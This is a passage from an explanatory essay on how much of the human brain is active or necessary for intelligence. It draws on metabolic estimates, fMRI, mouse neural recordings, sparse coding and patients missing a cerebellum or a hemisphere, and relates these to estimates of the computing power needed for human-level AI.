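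Later measurements suggest that spikes use less energy than Lennie thought. Attwell and Laughlin had multiplied the minimum amount of sodium that a spike requires by four to allow for waste. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, a review of the brain's energy supply, reports that the true amount is only about 25 percent above the minimum. But this correction affects only the energy needed to carry the spike through the neuron's own fibres. With the lower energy figure, Lennie's calculation gives about 0.22 spikes per second, or 1 neuron in 225.

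*Metabolic Estimates of Rate of Cortical Firing* (2015), a check of Lennie's work by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, tried the more generous assumption that essentially all of the brain's energy goes to signalling. Lennie's rate would then be too low by a factor of 8, and the energy would allow 1.3 spikes per second and an active fraction of about 2.6 percent.

Recordings from rodents give higher averages, of 1.5 to 4 spikes per second according to *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks*. But they are a poor guide to the human cortex, because a rat's cortex uses three times as much glucose per gram and less than a third as much energy per spike. Recordings also tend to miss the quietest cells, because an electrode can't detect a neuron that never fires. Nautilus' *Here's Why Your Brain Seems Mostly Dormant* notes that the cells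 researchers typically record in human patients fire tens to hundreds of times per second. Most of the cortex doesn't have enough energy to sustain that rate, so many other cells may fire only a few times a minute.

One percent is therefore a reasonable round figure for the active fraction of the human cortex, though the true value could be several times higher or lower. It is an average over the whole cortex, so busy areas can exceed it. When people go from darkness to a flickering display, their visual cortex uses about 50 percent more glucose. Lennie estimated from this that between 1 in 63 and 1 in 25 of its neurons are active, and thought 1 in 63 more likely. Even those figures may be too high, because one of the studies he relied on found that the brain uses much of the extra glucose without oxygen, and cells get far less ATP from glucose that way.

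National Geographic's *10% Myth, 1% Fact?* compared Lennie's result with the ten-percent myth, but his limit is on how many neurons can be active at once, not on how many a person uses over a lifetime.

### What a brain scan leaves out

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. The neurologist Marcus Raichle concludes in *The restless brain* that the fMRI signal matches the weak voltage changes in neurons receiving input better than it matches the stronger spikes neurons fire. A region could therefore appear active on a scan because it receives a lot of input, even if few of its neurons fire.

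A map shows only what is left after researchers subtract the comparison scan from the task scan, and the two scans are usually nearly identical. Scientific American's *The Brain's Dark Energy*, also by Raichle, explains that it takes computer analysis to tell them apart.

Raichle reports that a task often raises the brain's energy use by less than 5 percent of the baseline. This increase does not measure how much of the brain the task needs, because the task may also depend on activity that was already under way. A laptop may draw only slightly more power when its owner opens a document, but the word processor still depends on the operating system, which was already running. Similarly, a person who starts to read aloud may rely on knowledge and attention that were already using energy before the first word.

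It is less clear how much of the baseline is signalling. Raichle estimates 60 to 80 percent, far above the 13 percent that Lennie assigned to the pumping after spikes, but he advises caution. Most of the cortex's continuous electrical activity is voltage changes too small to make a neuron fire, and cells also spend energy replacing worn-out proteins. We can't use the estimate to work out how much of the baseline any one task needs, because some of the signalling may be unrelated to that task.

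Some areas become less active during a task, so a map that shows only increases omits them. Raichle noticed these areas when he subtracted task scans from scans of people at rest, instead of the other way round. An area near the middle of the brain's rear surface appeared almost every time, whatever the task. His colleague Gordon Shulman then combined nine studies with 134 participants and found a network of such areas, now called the default mode network.

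Maps also have a statistical threshold. The scanner divides the brain into small cubes, and software marks a cube as active only if its signal fits the expected response well enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. A blank area may have responded too weakly to stand out from the noise. Averaging over trials divides the noise by the square root of their number. If a task changes the signal in some area by 0.1 percent, and noise changes it by 1 percent from one trial to the next, the average of 25 trials is still uncertain by 0.2 percent, twice the size of the response. After 500 trials, the uncertainty is about 0.045 percent, less than half the size of the response.

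Gonzalez-Castillo, Saad and colleagues (2012), in *BOLD Connectivity Dynamics*, tested this with a simple task that combined visual stimulation and attention. They had only three participants, but each did the task 500 times. When the researchers averaged the trials and allowed for responses of different shapes, they found signal changes in time with the task in over 95 percent of the brain. They concluded that fMRI maps usually look sparse because the data are noisy and the software allows for too narrow a range of responses.

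Discover's *Does Brain Scanning Show Just the Tip of the Iceberg* describes a similar result from a study that used many people instead of many repetitions. Benjamin Thyreau and colleagues analysed scans of 1,326 people who watched videos of faces, and found responses in nearly the whole brain.

In *Whole-brain, gray and white matter time-locked functional signal changes with simple tasks*, Schilling, Li and colleagues (2023) studied volunteers as they watched a flashing checkerboard, tapped their fingers, or had a palm brushed, for 30 seconds at a time with 30-second breaks. Fifteen volunteers took part, 12 in each task. The researchers checked each brain region for a signal that rose and fell once a minute, more strongly than chance would produce in people at rest. In every task, nearly every region showed such a signal, including those in the white matter, which contains the brain's long-distance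 connections.

The white matter result warrants some caution because the link between the fMRI signal and neural activity is less clear there than in grey matter. Schilling and colleagues acknowledge that the widespread changes may partly reflect connections between blood vessels rather than neural activity. Even so, the usual picture of a few bright spots on a dark brain clearly understates how much of the brain responds to a task.

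All of this is consistent with an active fraction of 1 percent. The cubes in Schilling's scans were 3 millimetres across, so at Lennie's density of 40,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, each cube of cortex has about a million neurons. A scan can show that the cube as a whole responded, but not whether the change came from 3,000 of its neurons or 300,000.

### Recordings from single neurons

Researchers have to put electrodes into the brain to see what individual neurons do, and the broadest recordings come from mice. Most of these recordings use Neuropixels probes, thin needles with hundreds of recording sites. In 2019 Nicholas Steinmetz and colleagues published recordings of about 30,000 neurons in 42 brain areas. *Distributed Coding of Evidence Accumulation across the Mouse Brain*, a later analysis of the same data, describes the task. The mice saw pictures of varying contrast on the left,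 the right, both sides or neither, and turned a wheel to bring the clearer picture to the centre.

The International Brain Laboratory, a group of laboratories in Europe and the United States, has since mapped much more of the brain during a similar task. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings from 139 mice, with 699 probe insertions in 279 brain areas. The probes picked up 621,733 signal sources, many of which mixed several neurons together. Strict quality checks left 75,708 neurons that were clearly separated from their neighbours.

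In this task a picture appeared on one side of a screen, and the mouse had to turn a wheel with its front paws to move the picture to the middle. The mouse got a drop of water for a correct turn, or a burst of noise and a two-second wait for a mistake. The mice were right about 81 percent of the time.

The position of the picture affected the fewest neurons. During the first tenth of a second after it appeared, only 0.5 percent of neurons fired differently for left and right, after the researchers controlled for the mouse's choice and other variables. Even in the visual cortex, the share was no more than about 10 percent. Many neurons there respond to only a small part of the view, and the picture may have appeared outside that part. The signal reached the primary visual cortex after about 42 milliseconds and parts of the midbrain and hindbrain after 100 to 120.

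The mouse's choice involved more neurons. In the tenth of a second before the wheel moved, 4 percent of neurons fired differently depending on which way the mouse was about to turn it. Some of the strongest signals came from the midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum, which a forecaster would have left out by assuming that only the cortex is involved in choosing. Signals in many areas of cortex were weaker.

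Reward and movement affected activity in almost every region. The researchers could tell from nearly any region's activity whether the mouse had just been right or wrong. They could also estimate the wheel's speed from activity in 163 of the 201 regions with enough data. Some of the reward signal probably came from licking, because activity in several areas rose and fell about ten times per second, in time with the mice's tongue movements.

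Movement also had widespread effects on brain activity in experiments with other tasks. *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making* describes recordings from 51 brain regions in 15 mice that watched a moving pattern and licked when its speed changed. Signals related to licking were present throughout the brain.

Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication*, tested a new probe with four times the recording capacity of its predecessor. They used two at once in mice that had learned complex sequences of licks, and could reconstruct details of the movements from activity in more than 20 regions. Because they recorded many regions in one animal at the same time, they could also track where and when signals about the next movement emerged.

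The small percentages in the brain-wide map are the shares of neurons that distinguish left from right during a particular tenth of a second. A neuron that fires equally for both sides doesn't count, even if the mouse couldn't do the task without it. The percentages therefore don't mean that 0.5 percent of the brain sees the picture and 4 percent decides what to do.

Other ways of counting give much larger shares. In *Localized and global representation of prior value, sensory evidence, and choice*, mice judged the pitch of tones while researchers recorded 9,503 neurons in the prefrontal cortex, near the front of the brain. Of these, 3,077 (32 percent) became clearly more active at some point in the task. The International Brain Laboratory compared neural activity with video of each mouse's nose, paws, pupils and tongue. In most regions, the activity of more than half of the neurons varied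 with at least one of them.

### Silent neurons and sparse codes

A neuron can contribute to a signal by staying silent, so the 99 percent of cortical neurons that are not firing strongly are not necessarily spare capacity.

Suppose that a group of 1,000 neurons always has exactly 10 active at a time, and that its message depends on which 10. The number of ways to choose them is

1000! / (10! × 990!) ≈ 2.6 × 10<sup>23</sup>

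The base-2 logarithm of this number is about 78, so each pattern can signal up to about 78 bits. Without the 990 silent neurons, the remaining 10 could form only 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, patterns if each could be either on or off, which is 10 bits. The other 990 neurons accounted for most of the information because any of them could have fired but did not.

Neuroscientists call this arrangement a sparse code, and it uses scarce energy efficiently. In the example, each active neuron carries 7.8 bits. If 10 neurons are each on half the time, an average of five are active, and each carries only 2 bits. The neuroscientist Horace Barlow proposed in 1961 that the brain uses few active neurons to represent what it senses, well before anyone had worked out how much energy a spike uses in the human cortex. Lennie applied two mathematical models of energy-efficient codes to his own estimate of that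 energy. In one model, the most efficient fraction of neurons to have active was about 3 percent. In the other, it was between 1 and 4 percent for a group of neurons that has to represent 100 to 1,000 different things.

If the group in the example had 500 neurons instead of 1,000, with 10 still active, the code could signal about 68 bits instead of 78. A designer starting from scratch could therefore use half as many neurons and lose little capacity. But if a brain had already learned its code, removing a random half of the group would leave only about five of the ten active neurons in each pattern. The neurons that read the code would then receive damaged versions of everything they had learned to recognise.

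Silent neurons also process the signals they receive. By Lennie's figures, each cortical neuron has 17,500 synapses and the average neuron fires 0.16 times per second, so each neuron receives about 2,800 spikes per second. Half of them have no effect, which leaves 1,400 signals per second to combine. The average neuron fires about once for every 8,750 signals that get through. A program that copied this process would have to combine signals for the silent neurons too.

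For the same reason, a forecaster can't multiply an estimate of the brain's computing power by 1 percent just because only 1 percent of neurons are active. Open Philanthropy's preferred method counts the signals that cross synapses, and its total is already low because neurons fire so rarely. Multiplying by the active fraction would count the low firing rate twice. That adjustment would make more sense for an estimate that assumed every neuron was firing at its maximum rate.

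A low active fraction does even less to reduce the memory a machine needs, because nobody knows in advance which neurons the next question will activate. An artificial network with a mixture-of-experts design likewise has to keep all its sub-networks available, though it runs only a few for each piece of input.

### Activity that a task may not need

A task does not necessarily need every region that responds to it, because activity can spread through the brain as a consequence of doing the task. When a mouse turns a wheel, its brain may send copies of the movement command to other regions, receive sensations from the paws, and suppress sensations that the movement causes. The mouse also becomes more alert. All of this can change the activity of a region that has no part in deciding which way to turn.

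*The spatial and temporal structure of neural activity across the fly brain* describes how researchers can make a fruit fly fight, court a mate or lay eggs by switching on small, well-defined groups of neurons. Yet when a fly walks, activity also changes in regions that deal with vision and smell, and in many others beyond the circuits that produce the movement. A forecaster who relied on the recordings alone would greatly overestimate how much of the brain is needed to start the behaviour. The neurons that start a fight can't carry it out alone, though, because the fly also needs the circuits that control its legs and wings.

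The International Brain Laboratory's researchers note that earlier studies of mice identified regions where activity seemed to track a decision, but that silencing some of those regions hardly changed the animals' behaviour. The regions may only have been receiving signals about a decision made elsewhere, or other regions may have taken over their function. Recordings of normal activity can't show which is true.

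## How much of the brain can be lost without losing intelligence?

Some people have grown up without a cerebellum, and so with about a fifth of the usual number of neurons, and can talk and have a family. Others have lost the use of half of their cerebral cortex and finished high school with nearly average IQ scores. These cases show that a person can think with much less than a whole brain. But almost all of these people have some impairment, and none has lost both the cerebellum and the use of half the cortex.

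### What damage can show

If a person can no longer do a task after a stroke, the lost tissue was probably necessary for it. Brain scans are a less reliable guide to which tissue a task needs. For example, scans often show activity on both sides of the brain during language tasks, but injuries usually show that language depends on the left hemisphere (Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues, 2022, *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*).

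If a person can still do a task after a brain injury, the surviving tissue is enough for that task. This puts an upper limit on how much of the brain the task needs, but after most injuries the limit is too high to be useful. If someone loses 2 percent of the brain and still plays chess, we learn that the other 98 percent is enough for chess, but not whether 20 percent would be. Only people who have lost much of the brain can provide a lower limit, and they are rare.

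Redundancy can make tissue look less important than it is. *Category-selective deficits are the exception and not the rule* describes 64 patients with damage to the rear underside of the brain, an area that helps people recognise words, objects and faces. The paper argues that the two hemispheres share this work. Damage to one side impairs recognition, but never as much as the same amount of damage spread over both sides, because the intact side can partly compensate.

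The surviving tissue can also take on new work, especially if the damage happens early in life. When it does, the patient's success shows that the remaining tissue is enough, but not that the lost region was unimportant in a normal brain. A designer of machines could copy either the reorganised arrangement or the normal one.

Sudden damage can make tissue look more necessary than it is, because intact regions that lose their usual input may work badly for a while. Neurologists call this diaschisis. Strokes can also mislead researchers. A stroke affects whatever its artery supplied, so two regions may be damaged together so often that researchers attribute the resulting problem to the wrong one.

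### People born without a cerebellum

The cerebellum has 80 percent of the brain's neurons, so its absence is the largest loss on record by neuron count. *A new case of complete primary cerebellar agenesis* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2014) describes a 24-year-old woman who went to hospital with dizziness, nausea and vomiting. Scans showed no trace of a cerebellum. She had first stood unaided at four, spoken intelligibly at six and walked unaided at seven, and she had never run or jumped. She did not go to school, but she was married and had a daughter. Yu and colleagues judged that she had mild mental impairment and moderate problems with movement.

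Her lack of education makes her mental impairment hard to interpret, because people with healthy brains also do worse on many tests if they never went to school. *Absence of associative motor learning and impaired time perception* (2018) reports more specific losses in a 26-year-old woman with the same condition. She had an impaired sense of time and could not learn a movement by association, which is how most people come to blink at a tone that precedes a puff of air. By then, doctors had described only eleven living people with the condition.

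Many people with little or no cerebellum die young, and most have small remnants of it, according to *Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria*, a long-term study of one patient. The reported effects on survivors vary. A 58-year-old woman with almost no cerebellum had no intellectual disability, and a 22-year-old man had problems only with movement. Another patient moved normally but had learning difficulties.

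Older cases are even harder to judge. A man known as H.C. died in 1939 at 76, and anatomists discovered only when they dissected his body that he had no cerebellum. Stories circulated about how well he could move, but a 1994 article dismissed them as medical myth. In *Cerebellar agenesis revisited*, Boyd challenged that dismissal using new information about the man's health and employment.

The published cases are not a fair sample, so they don't show what usually happens to a person without a cerebellum. H.C. might never have been noticed if his body had not been dissected, so doctors probably miss some people who do well. Others die before anyone can test them. But a single well-documented case is enough to show what is possible, and Yu's patient talked, walked and had a family with perhaps 17 billion neurons instead of 86 billion. Nobody has counted her neurons, so this estimate assumes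 that the rest of her brain was normal.

### Damage to a developed cerebellum

People can live without a cerebellum, but Schmahmann and Sherman (1998), in *The cerebellar cognitive affective syndrome*, found that damage to it can have a large effect on thinking. Over seven years they examined 20 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital, excluding anyone who had damage elsewhere in the brain. Thirteen had had strokes, three had an inflamed cerebellum after an infection, three had a cerebellum that was wasting away, and one had just had a tumour removed from the cerebellum.

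Eighteen of the 20 had trouble with planning, switching between tasks or similar kinds of mental control, and 19 had trouble drawing or copying a diagram. Fifteen behaved differently from before. Some became emotionally flat, while others were impulsive and made inappropriate jokes. The table shows how far the patients' average scores were from those of healthy people of the same age. On an IQ test, one standard deviation is 15 points.

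| Test | Difference from the norm, in standard deviations | Patients tested |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | −0.13 | 10 |
| Repeating digits in order | −0.51 | 15 |
| Full-scale IQ | −1.0 | 13 |
| Naming animals | −1.5 | 10 |
| Listing words that start with a given letter | −2.7 | 16 |
| Copying a complex figure | −5.9 | 13 |

The patients' average IQ of about 85 may understate their loss. They averaged nearly 14 years of education, so most would probably have scored above 100 before they fell ill. But their trouble copying a figure may partly reflect clumsy hands, which are a common result of injury to the cerebellum. Slurred speech doesn't explain their trouble listing words, because some patients who spoke almost normally did worse than others with severe slurring.

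One patient, the communications director of a mutual fund company, had a stroke that affected part of the right side of her cerebellum. She went to work the same day and noticed that she could no longer keep several things in mind at once. Financial decisions she used to make easily were now very difficult. On a short examination eight days later she could recall words and name objects without trouble, so her doctors might have missed the problem if she had not described it.

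Later studies confirm that such losses are real. Ahmadian, van Baarsen and colleagues (2019), in *The Cerebellar Cognitive Affective Syndrome*, combined ten studies with 212 patients and 209 healthy people of similar age and education. The patients did significantly worse on five of twelve tests: listing words by first letter, listing words by category, arranging coloured blocks to match a pattern, remembering pictures, and naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. They repeated digits in order as well as the healthy group did, so a general lack of attention or effort doesn't explain the results. The size of the effect is uncertain because the ten studies gave the tests in rather different ways.

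Damage to the cerebellum may do so much harm partly because of diaschisis, a loss of function in undamaged parts of the brain that are connected to the damaged part. Schmahmann and Sherman measured blood flow in two of their patients and found that it was low in large parts of the cerebral cortex, although the cortex was undamaged. A cortex that has relied on signals from the cerebellum for decades works badly without them, but in a person who never had a cerebellum, the cortex has developed without them from the start. Early loss is not always milder, though. Children born without the vermis, the middle part of the cerebellum, often have severe autism-like symptoms and are very slow to learn language.

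Some adults also recover well. A stroke destroyed almost all of the right side of one lawyer's cerebellum and much of the left. Two weeks later he needed two people to help him walk, swore often and tried to kiss the examiner. After nine months his verbal IQ was high average and his non-verbal IQ was average. He still had mild trouble with visual memory and with arranging things in space, and he remained somewhat disinhibited. He may have reached these scores with less than half of his brain's neurons.

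### Life with one hemisphere

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one cerebral hemisphere to stop severe epileptic seizures that drugs can't control. They may take out the entire hemisphere, or remove its cortex and leave the structures underneath. In a third operation, hemispherotomy, they cut the hemisphere's connections to the rest of the brain and leave it in the skull. In *Hemispherectomy*, Carson, Javedan and colleagues reviewed 52 operations performed at Johns Hopkins Hospital between 1975 and 1994. Surgeons removed only the cortex in 50 of them, so people said to live with "half a brain" have often lost a good deal less than half.

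*The Cognitive Outcome of Hemispherectomy in 71 Children* (Pulsifer, Brandt and colleagues, 2004) is the largest early study of how such patients think. The children had their operations at Johns Hopkins between 1968 and 1997. In 37 of them the seizures came from Rasmussen syndrome, an inflammation that gradually destroys one hemisphere, and in 27 from cortex that formed abnormally before birth. According to a summary in *Hemihydranencephaly*, an article about people born with only one hemisphere, the children were 7.2 years old on average at surgery, and their cognitive performance changed little afterwards.

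The children had still lost some abilities, and the operation removed a hemisphere that was already badly diseased. Cleveland Clinic's *Seizure freedom is the best single predictor of functional outcome* describes 170 children who had such operations. Before surgery, almost all of them were weak on one side of the body, with no useful movement in that hand, and some had problems with vision, language or thinking. How well they managed later depended most on whether the seizures had stopped, which suggests that a hemisphere with constant seizures can do more harm than good.

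The healthy hemisphere may also have taken over some functions before the operation. *Adaptive Neuroplastic Responses in Early and Late Hemispherectomized Monkeys* warns that the diseased hemisphere can mask this reorganisation, making recovery after surgery look faster than it was. To measure the effect of losing a hemisphere, researchers have to compare patients with healthy people rather than with their own condition before surgery.

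*Reorganization of the Social Brain* compared four adults who had had the operation between the ages of 3 months and 20 years with four healthy volunteers. Three of the patients had lost the right hemisphere, and their average IQ was 93.7, against 98.8 for the volunteers. Their verbal scores were nearly the same as the volunteers' (100.3 against 103.5), but their perceptual scores were lower (83.7 against 94.5). This fits a wider tendency for verbal ability to survive these operations better than visual-spatial ability, whichever side the surgeons operate on. The fourth patient, who had lost the left hemisphere, had similar scores.

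Three people are far too few to establish an average. With a standard deviation of 12.7 points, the 95 percent margin of error is 4.303 × 12.7 / √3, or about 31 points either way. All four patients had also finished high school, so they were probably among those who had done best. As with the cerebellum, these cases show what is possible, but we can't infer from them what is typical.

The left hemisphere normally handles most language, so patients who lose it are of special interest. *Language after Hemispherotomy in Rasmussen Syndrome* (Varadkar and Tisdall, 2016) summarises a study from Paris of six children whose left hemisphere was disconnected between the ages of 4.1 and 8.4. Four had already lost some language before the operation. Their verbal comprehension returned to normal after 3 to 8.3 years, but they remained weak at judging grammar, repeating words and producing sentences.

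*The role of early immunotherapy in rasmussen's encephalitis*, a 2026 review, describes what seems to be the same study and counts any verbal IQ above 70 as "normal", so a child could qualify with a score almost 30 points below average. The review also cites a series of 44 patients in which 64 percent had stable cognitive function after surgery. Stable means that their function did not decline, but it may have been low both before and after surgery.

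The effect of age on recovery is unclear. Recovery is generally thought to be better after early loss, but *Characterizing cognitive and neuropsychological outcomes following pediatric hemispherectomy*, a conference abstract, reports that neither age at surgery nor age when seizures began predicted which patients later had a cognitive or related diagnosis. Surgery on the left side raised the risk of aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage. The effect of age may be hard to separate from that of the cause of the seizures, since abnormal cortex is present from birth and Rasmussen syndrome develops later.

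At least one person has done well after losing a hemisphere as an adult. *Case Report* (Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues, 2022) describes a middle-aged man as high-functioning six years after surgeons disconnected one of his hemispheres because of a massive stroke. The networks in his remaining hemisphere were more strongly connected to one another than those in 20 healthy people. The stronger connections may be how his brain adapted, but scans of one man can't show whether they helped him.

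The benefit of having two hemispheres is clearest in vision. Each hemisphere normally processes the opposite half of the visual field, so people who lose one usually become blind in that half. Recognition can also suffer. *Functional Resilience of the Neural Visual Recognition System Post-Pediatric Occipitotemporal Resection* found that people who had visual cortex removed from one side in childhood were worse at recognising faces and objects, but not words. It argues that faces and objects normally use both hemispheres, while words rely mainly on the left. Yet *Large-scale resculpting of cortical circuits in children after surgical resection* found largely normal visual perception in nine children whose operations ranged from removal of a small area to a complete hemispherectomy. The recognition deficits are probably mild enough for a small study to miss.

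A hemisphere can reorganise even more thoroughly if it has been the only one since birth. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* notes that a person born with one hemisphere can develop maps of both halves of the visual field in it. It also describes a woman who speaks English and Russian despite growing up without her left temporal lobe, which normally handles much of language processing. The review uses such cases to argue that the mind is not identical with the brain, but they fit just as well with the ordinary view that a growing brain can put the same functions in different areas.

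*Hemihydranencephaly* concludes that one hemisphere connected to an apparently intact brainstem is enough for higher thought to develop. The evidence supports that conclusion if "enough" allows for some losses in perception and language.

### Hydrocephalus

The most extreme claims about missing brain tissue come from cases of hydrocephalus, a condition in which fluid builds up in the ventricles, the hollow spaces inside the brain. It affects 0.5 to 1 in 1,000 newborns. Unless surgeons drain the fluid through a tube, it pushes the brain outwards against the skull.

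In the 1970s the British paediatrician John Lorber used brain scanning, then new, to examine adults and older children who had been treated for hydrocephalus. *Science* reported on his work in 1980 under the title "Is your brain really necessary?" *Long-term memory*, an article on memory and brain size, recounts his claims. Lorber studied 600 people, and in 60 of them fluid supposedly filled 95 percent of the skull. Half of those 60 had above-average IQs. The best known was a student with an IQ of 126 and a first-class degree in mathematics. Lorber said that the layer of tissue around the student's ventricles was about a millimetre thick instead of the usual 4.5 centimetres, and that his brain might weigh 50 grams or 150 grams.

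Those weights are about 3 and 10 percent of a typical 1.5-kilogram brain. If the claim is true, a tenth of the brain or less is enough for a mathematics degree. But a normal cerebellum weighs about 150 grams, and the brainstem and other deep structures together weigh almost as much. Either the student had lost most of these too, or Lorber was describing only the upper part of the brain. His two figures also differ by a factor of three, so they were clearly guesses rather than measurements.

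Pressure can't shrink living tissue to a twentieth of its volume, because cells are mostly water, which hardly compresses. It can stretch the cortex into a thinner sheet over a larger area without killing its neurons, so a common objection is that the student's tissue was squeezed rather than missing. But if the student had most of the usual number of neurons, the figure of 95 percent must have been too high. Early scans can't show whether it was, and nobody counted the neurons.

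Later evidence doesn't settle the question either. *The relationship between ventricular dilatation, neuropathological and neurobehavioural changes in hydrocephalic rats* cites Lorber's student and a similar report by Feuillet and colleagues, but describes the research on how disability relates to ventricle size as conflicting. It attributes much of the harm to damaged white matter. So the thickness of the remaining tissue may be a poor guide to how well a person can think.

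*Alterations in Cortical Thickness and White Matter Integrity* compared healthy schoolchildren with schoolchildren who had mild or moderate hydrocephalus. The children with hydrocephalus had thinner cortex in two areas of the left hemisphere, but their IQs did not differ from those of the healthy children, and cortical thickness did not predict IQ within either group. These children had lost far less tissue than Lorber's student was supposed to have, so they can't confirm his case. In *Abstracts from Hydrocephalus 2023* (2023), a London team that tested 30 adults with long-standing enlarged ventricles wrote that objective data on such patients were still lacking.

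Hydrocephalus therefore gives no reliable figure for how much of the brain a person needs to be intelligent. Some people with very large ventricles clearly think well, but a scan that shows a skull mostly full of fluid doesn't show how many neurons or synapses are left.

### Which regions does reasoning depend on?

IQ may not be the best measure of what these patients have lost. Neurologists have long known that people with damage to the frontal lobes, the front part of the cortex, often keep a normal IQ despite impaired thinking. As *Binet's Error* explains, the psychologist John Duncan resolved this paradox by distinguishing crystallised intelligence, which is what a person has already learned, such as vocabulary, from fluid intelligence, which is the ability to solve new problems. Standard IQ tests measure both, so learned knowledge can hide a loss of problem-solving ability. Schmahmann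 and Sherman's patients fit this pattern, with almost normal vocabulary but poor planning.

Duncan also devised a task that exposes the problem. Pairs of letters and digits flash on a screen, and the person has to read out only the letters on one side and switch sides at a signal. Patients with frontal damage can understand and remember these rules and still fail to follow them.

In brain scans, many kinds of difficult task activate the same set of regions, called the multiple-demand network. It includes parts of the frontal lobes and the parietal lobes behind them. *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network* suggests that such regions help people select the relevant steps of a complex task. People with lower fluid intelligence make more errors as the number of rules increases, even when they know that some of the rules do not currently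 apply.

Some studies of brain injuries suggest that reasoning needs this network. *Intra- and Inter-individual Variability of Executive Functions* reports that frontal damage lowers scores on tests of fluid intelligence, and that Woolgar and colleagues found this particularly for damage inside the network. *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions* (Smith, Pinasco and colleagues, 2022) also links the loss of fluid intelligence to damage there. It notes that this loss explains poor performance on several classic laboratory tests but not on a more lifelike task. A person may therefore need other regions to manage everyday life, even if the network is enough for solving puzzles.

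Cipolotti and colleagues studied a larger group and reached a different conclusion. They tested 165 healthy people and 227 patients with damage in one hemisphere, mostly from tumours and strokes. Each of the test's 12 puzzles was a grid of geometric figures with one missing, and the person had to choose the missing figure. Healthy people solved 8.7 puzzles on average. Patients with damage to the left frontal lobe solved 7.7, and those with damage to the right solved 6.5. Patients with damage elsewhere solved 8.1, which was not significantly different from the healthy score.

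Because neighbouring regions tend to be injured together, the researchers divided the brain into small cubes and built a network model of them. One layer recorded how often two cubes were damaged together, and another recorded how badly the patients with that damage did on the test. After separating the two, the researchers still found that low scores were mainly associated with damage to the right frontal lobe.

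Damage to the multiple-demand network made no significant difference in this study, but the test was weak. Only 23 of the 176 patients with usable scans had no damage to the network, so there were few people to compare with the rest. The researchers also measured how much of each injury lay inside the network, not how much of the network the injury destroyed. A tiny injury entirely within the network would count as 100 percent, while a huge one that destroyed half the network might count as 30 percent. In a separate analysis, damage to one part of the network, on the right side of the frontal lobe, did predict lower scores.

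On both accounts, damage to some frontal regions impairs reasoning more than damage to most other places in the brain. Neither account shows that those regions could reason alone. Cipolotti and colleagues excluded patients with serious problems in perception or language, and solving the puzzles requires seeing the figures. Right frontal damage also reduced reasoning without abolishing it. The average loss was 2.2 puzzles, or about 14 points on an IQ scale.

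The puzzles can also help test whether reasoning needs the brain's language areas, because they contain no words and people with severe aphasia can attempt them. Cipolotti and colleagues note that earlier researchers disagreed about whether aphasia lowers scores. If someone with almost no language solves the puzzles well, language areas are not necessary for this kind of reasoning. A poor score is less informative, because the stroke may also have damaged neighbouring regions.

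### How small a share could be enough?

The table shows roughly how much of the brain remains in the most extreme cases, based on each region's typical neuron count and mass. For people with one working hemisphere, the third column gives a range because the loss may include only grey matter or also the white matter beneath it.

| Case | Neurons left | Mass left | Abilities in the best-documented cases |
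|---|---|---|---|
| No cerebellum from birth | 20% | 90% | Mild mental impairment, moderate problems with movement |
| Cortex of one hemisphere lost or disconnected | 91% | 59–79% | IQ slightly below average, weaker perception |
| Lorber's student, if his guess was right | Unknown | 3–10% | IQ of 126 |

Apart from Lorber's claim, the smallest share of the brain that has supported a roughly normal mind is about 20 percent by neuron count and 60 percent by mass. These two limits come from different people. No known patient lacks both the cerebellum and half of the cortex, so the limits don't show that the remaining 11 percent of neurons would be enough. A woman without a cerebellum may use parts of both cerebral hemispheres to control movements that the cerebellum would normally refine, and a man with one hemisphere may depend on his cerebellum more than other people do.

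The same reasoning gives absurd results within the cortex. Some people manage without the left hemisphere and others without the right, but nobody could manage without both. Cipolotti's patients with damage outside the frontal lobes did about as well as healthy people, but each had lost a different piece. A patient who had lost all those pieces would be blind and unable to understand the instructions.

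The limit of 20 percent also matters less for a forecast about computing power than it seems to, because most of the cerebellum's neurons have very few incoming connections. With five each, 69 billion neurons would have about 3.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> synapses, less than half of 1 percent of the brain's 10<sup>14</sup> or more. The cerebellum's other neurons have many more connections, but there are far fewer of them. A person without a cerebellum therefore probably has most of the usual number of synapses, while a person who has lost half of the cortex may have only about half.

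If computing power is proportional to the number of synapses, the evidence from these patients roughly halves the estimate of the computing power a human-level machine needs. Open Philanthropy's figure of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s would fall to about 5 × 10<sup>14</sup>, a small change given how uncertain that figure is.

But these people use what remains of their brains to talk, recognise their friends, plan their days and remember their childhoods. A single task, such as reading a sentence aloud, could need much less of the brain, and we could learn how much from brain damage only if someone lost nearly everything else and could still read. Hillis's proposal to whittle the brain down to an essential core remains a thought experiment, because illness and surgery leave far more than that core intact.

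## What do smaller brains show about the minimum?

A person who has lost half of the cortex still has far more brain tissue than a healthy crow or parrot. Yet some of these birds make tools and plan ahead with only a few percent as many neurons as a person. These birds show that some abilities need much less tissue than cases of brain injury could reveal. They can't show the same for language or science, because no animal with such a small brain has either.

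### Brain size and intelligence in people

People with larger brains score slightly higher on intelligence tests. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, combined 194 samples with 26,764 people and found a correlation of 0.24, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. When they repeated the analysis with every reasonable choice of studies and methods they could identify, the results ranged from 0.10 to 0.37. They think even 0.24 is too high, because researchers are more likely to publish strong correlations than weak ones. The first study to measure this relationship with MRI scans, in 1991, reported 0.51 from only 40 students.

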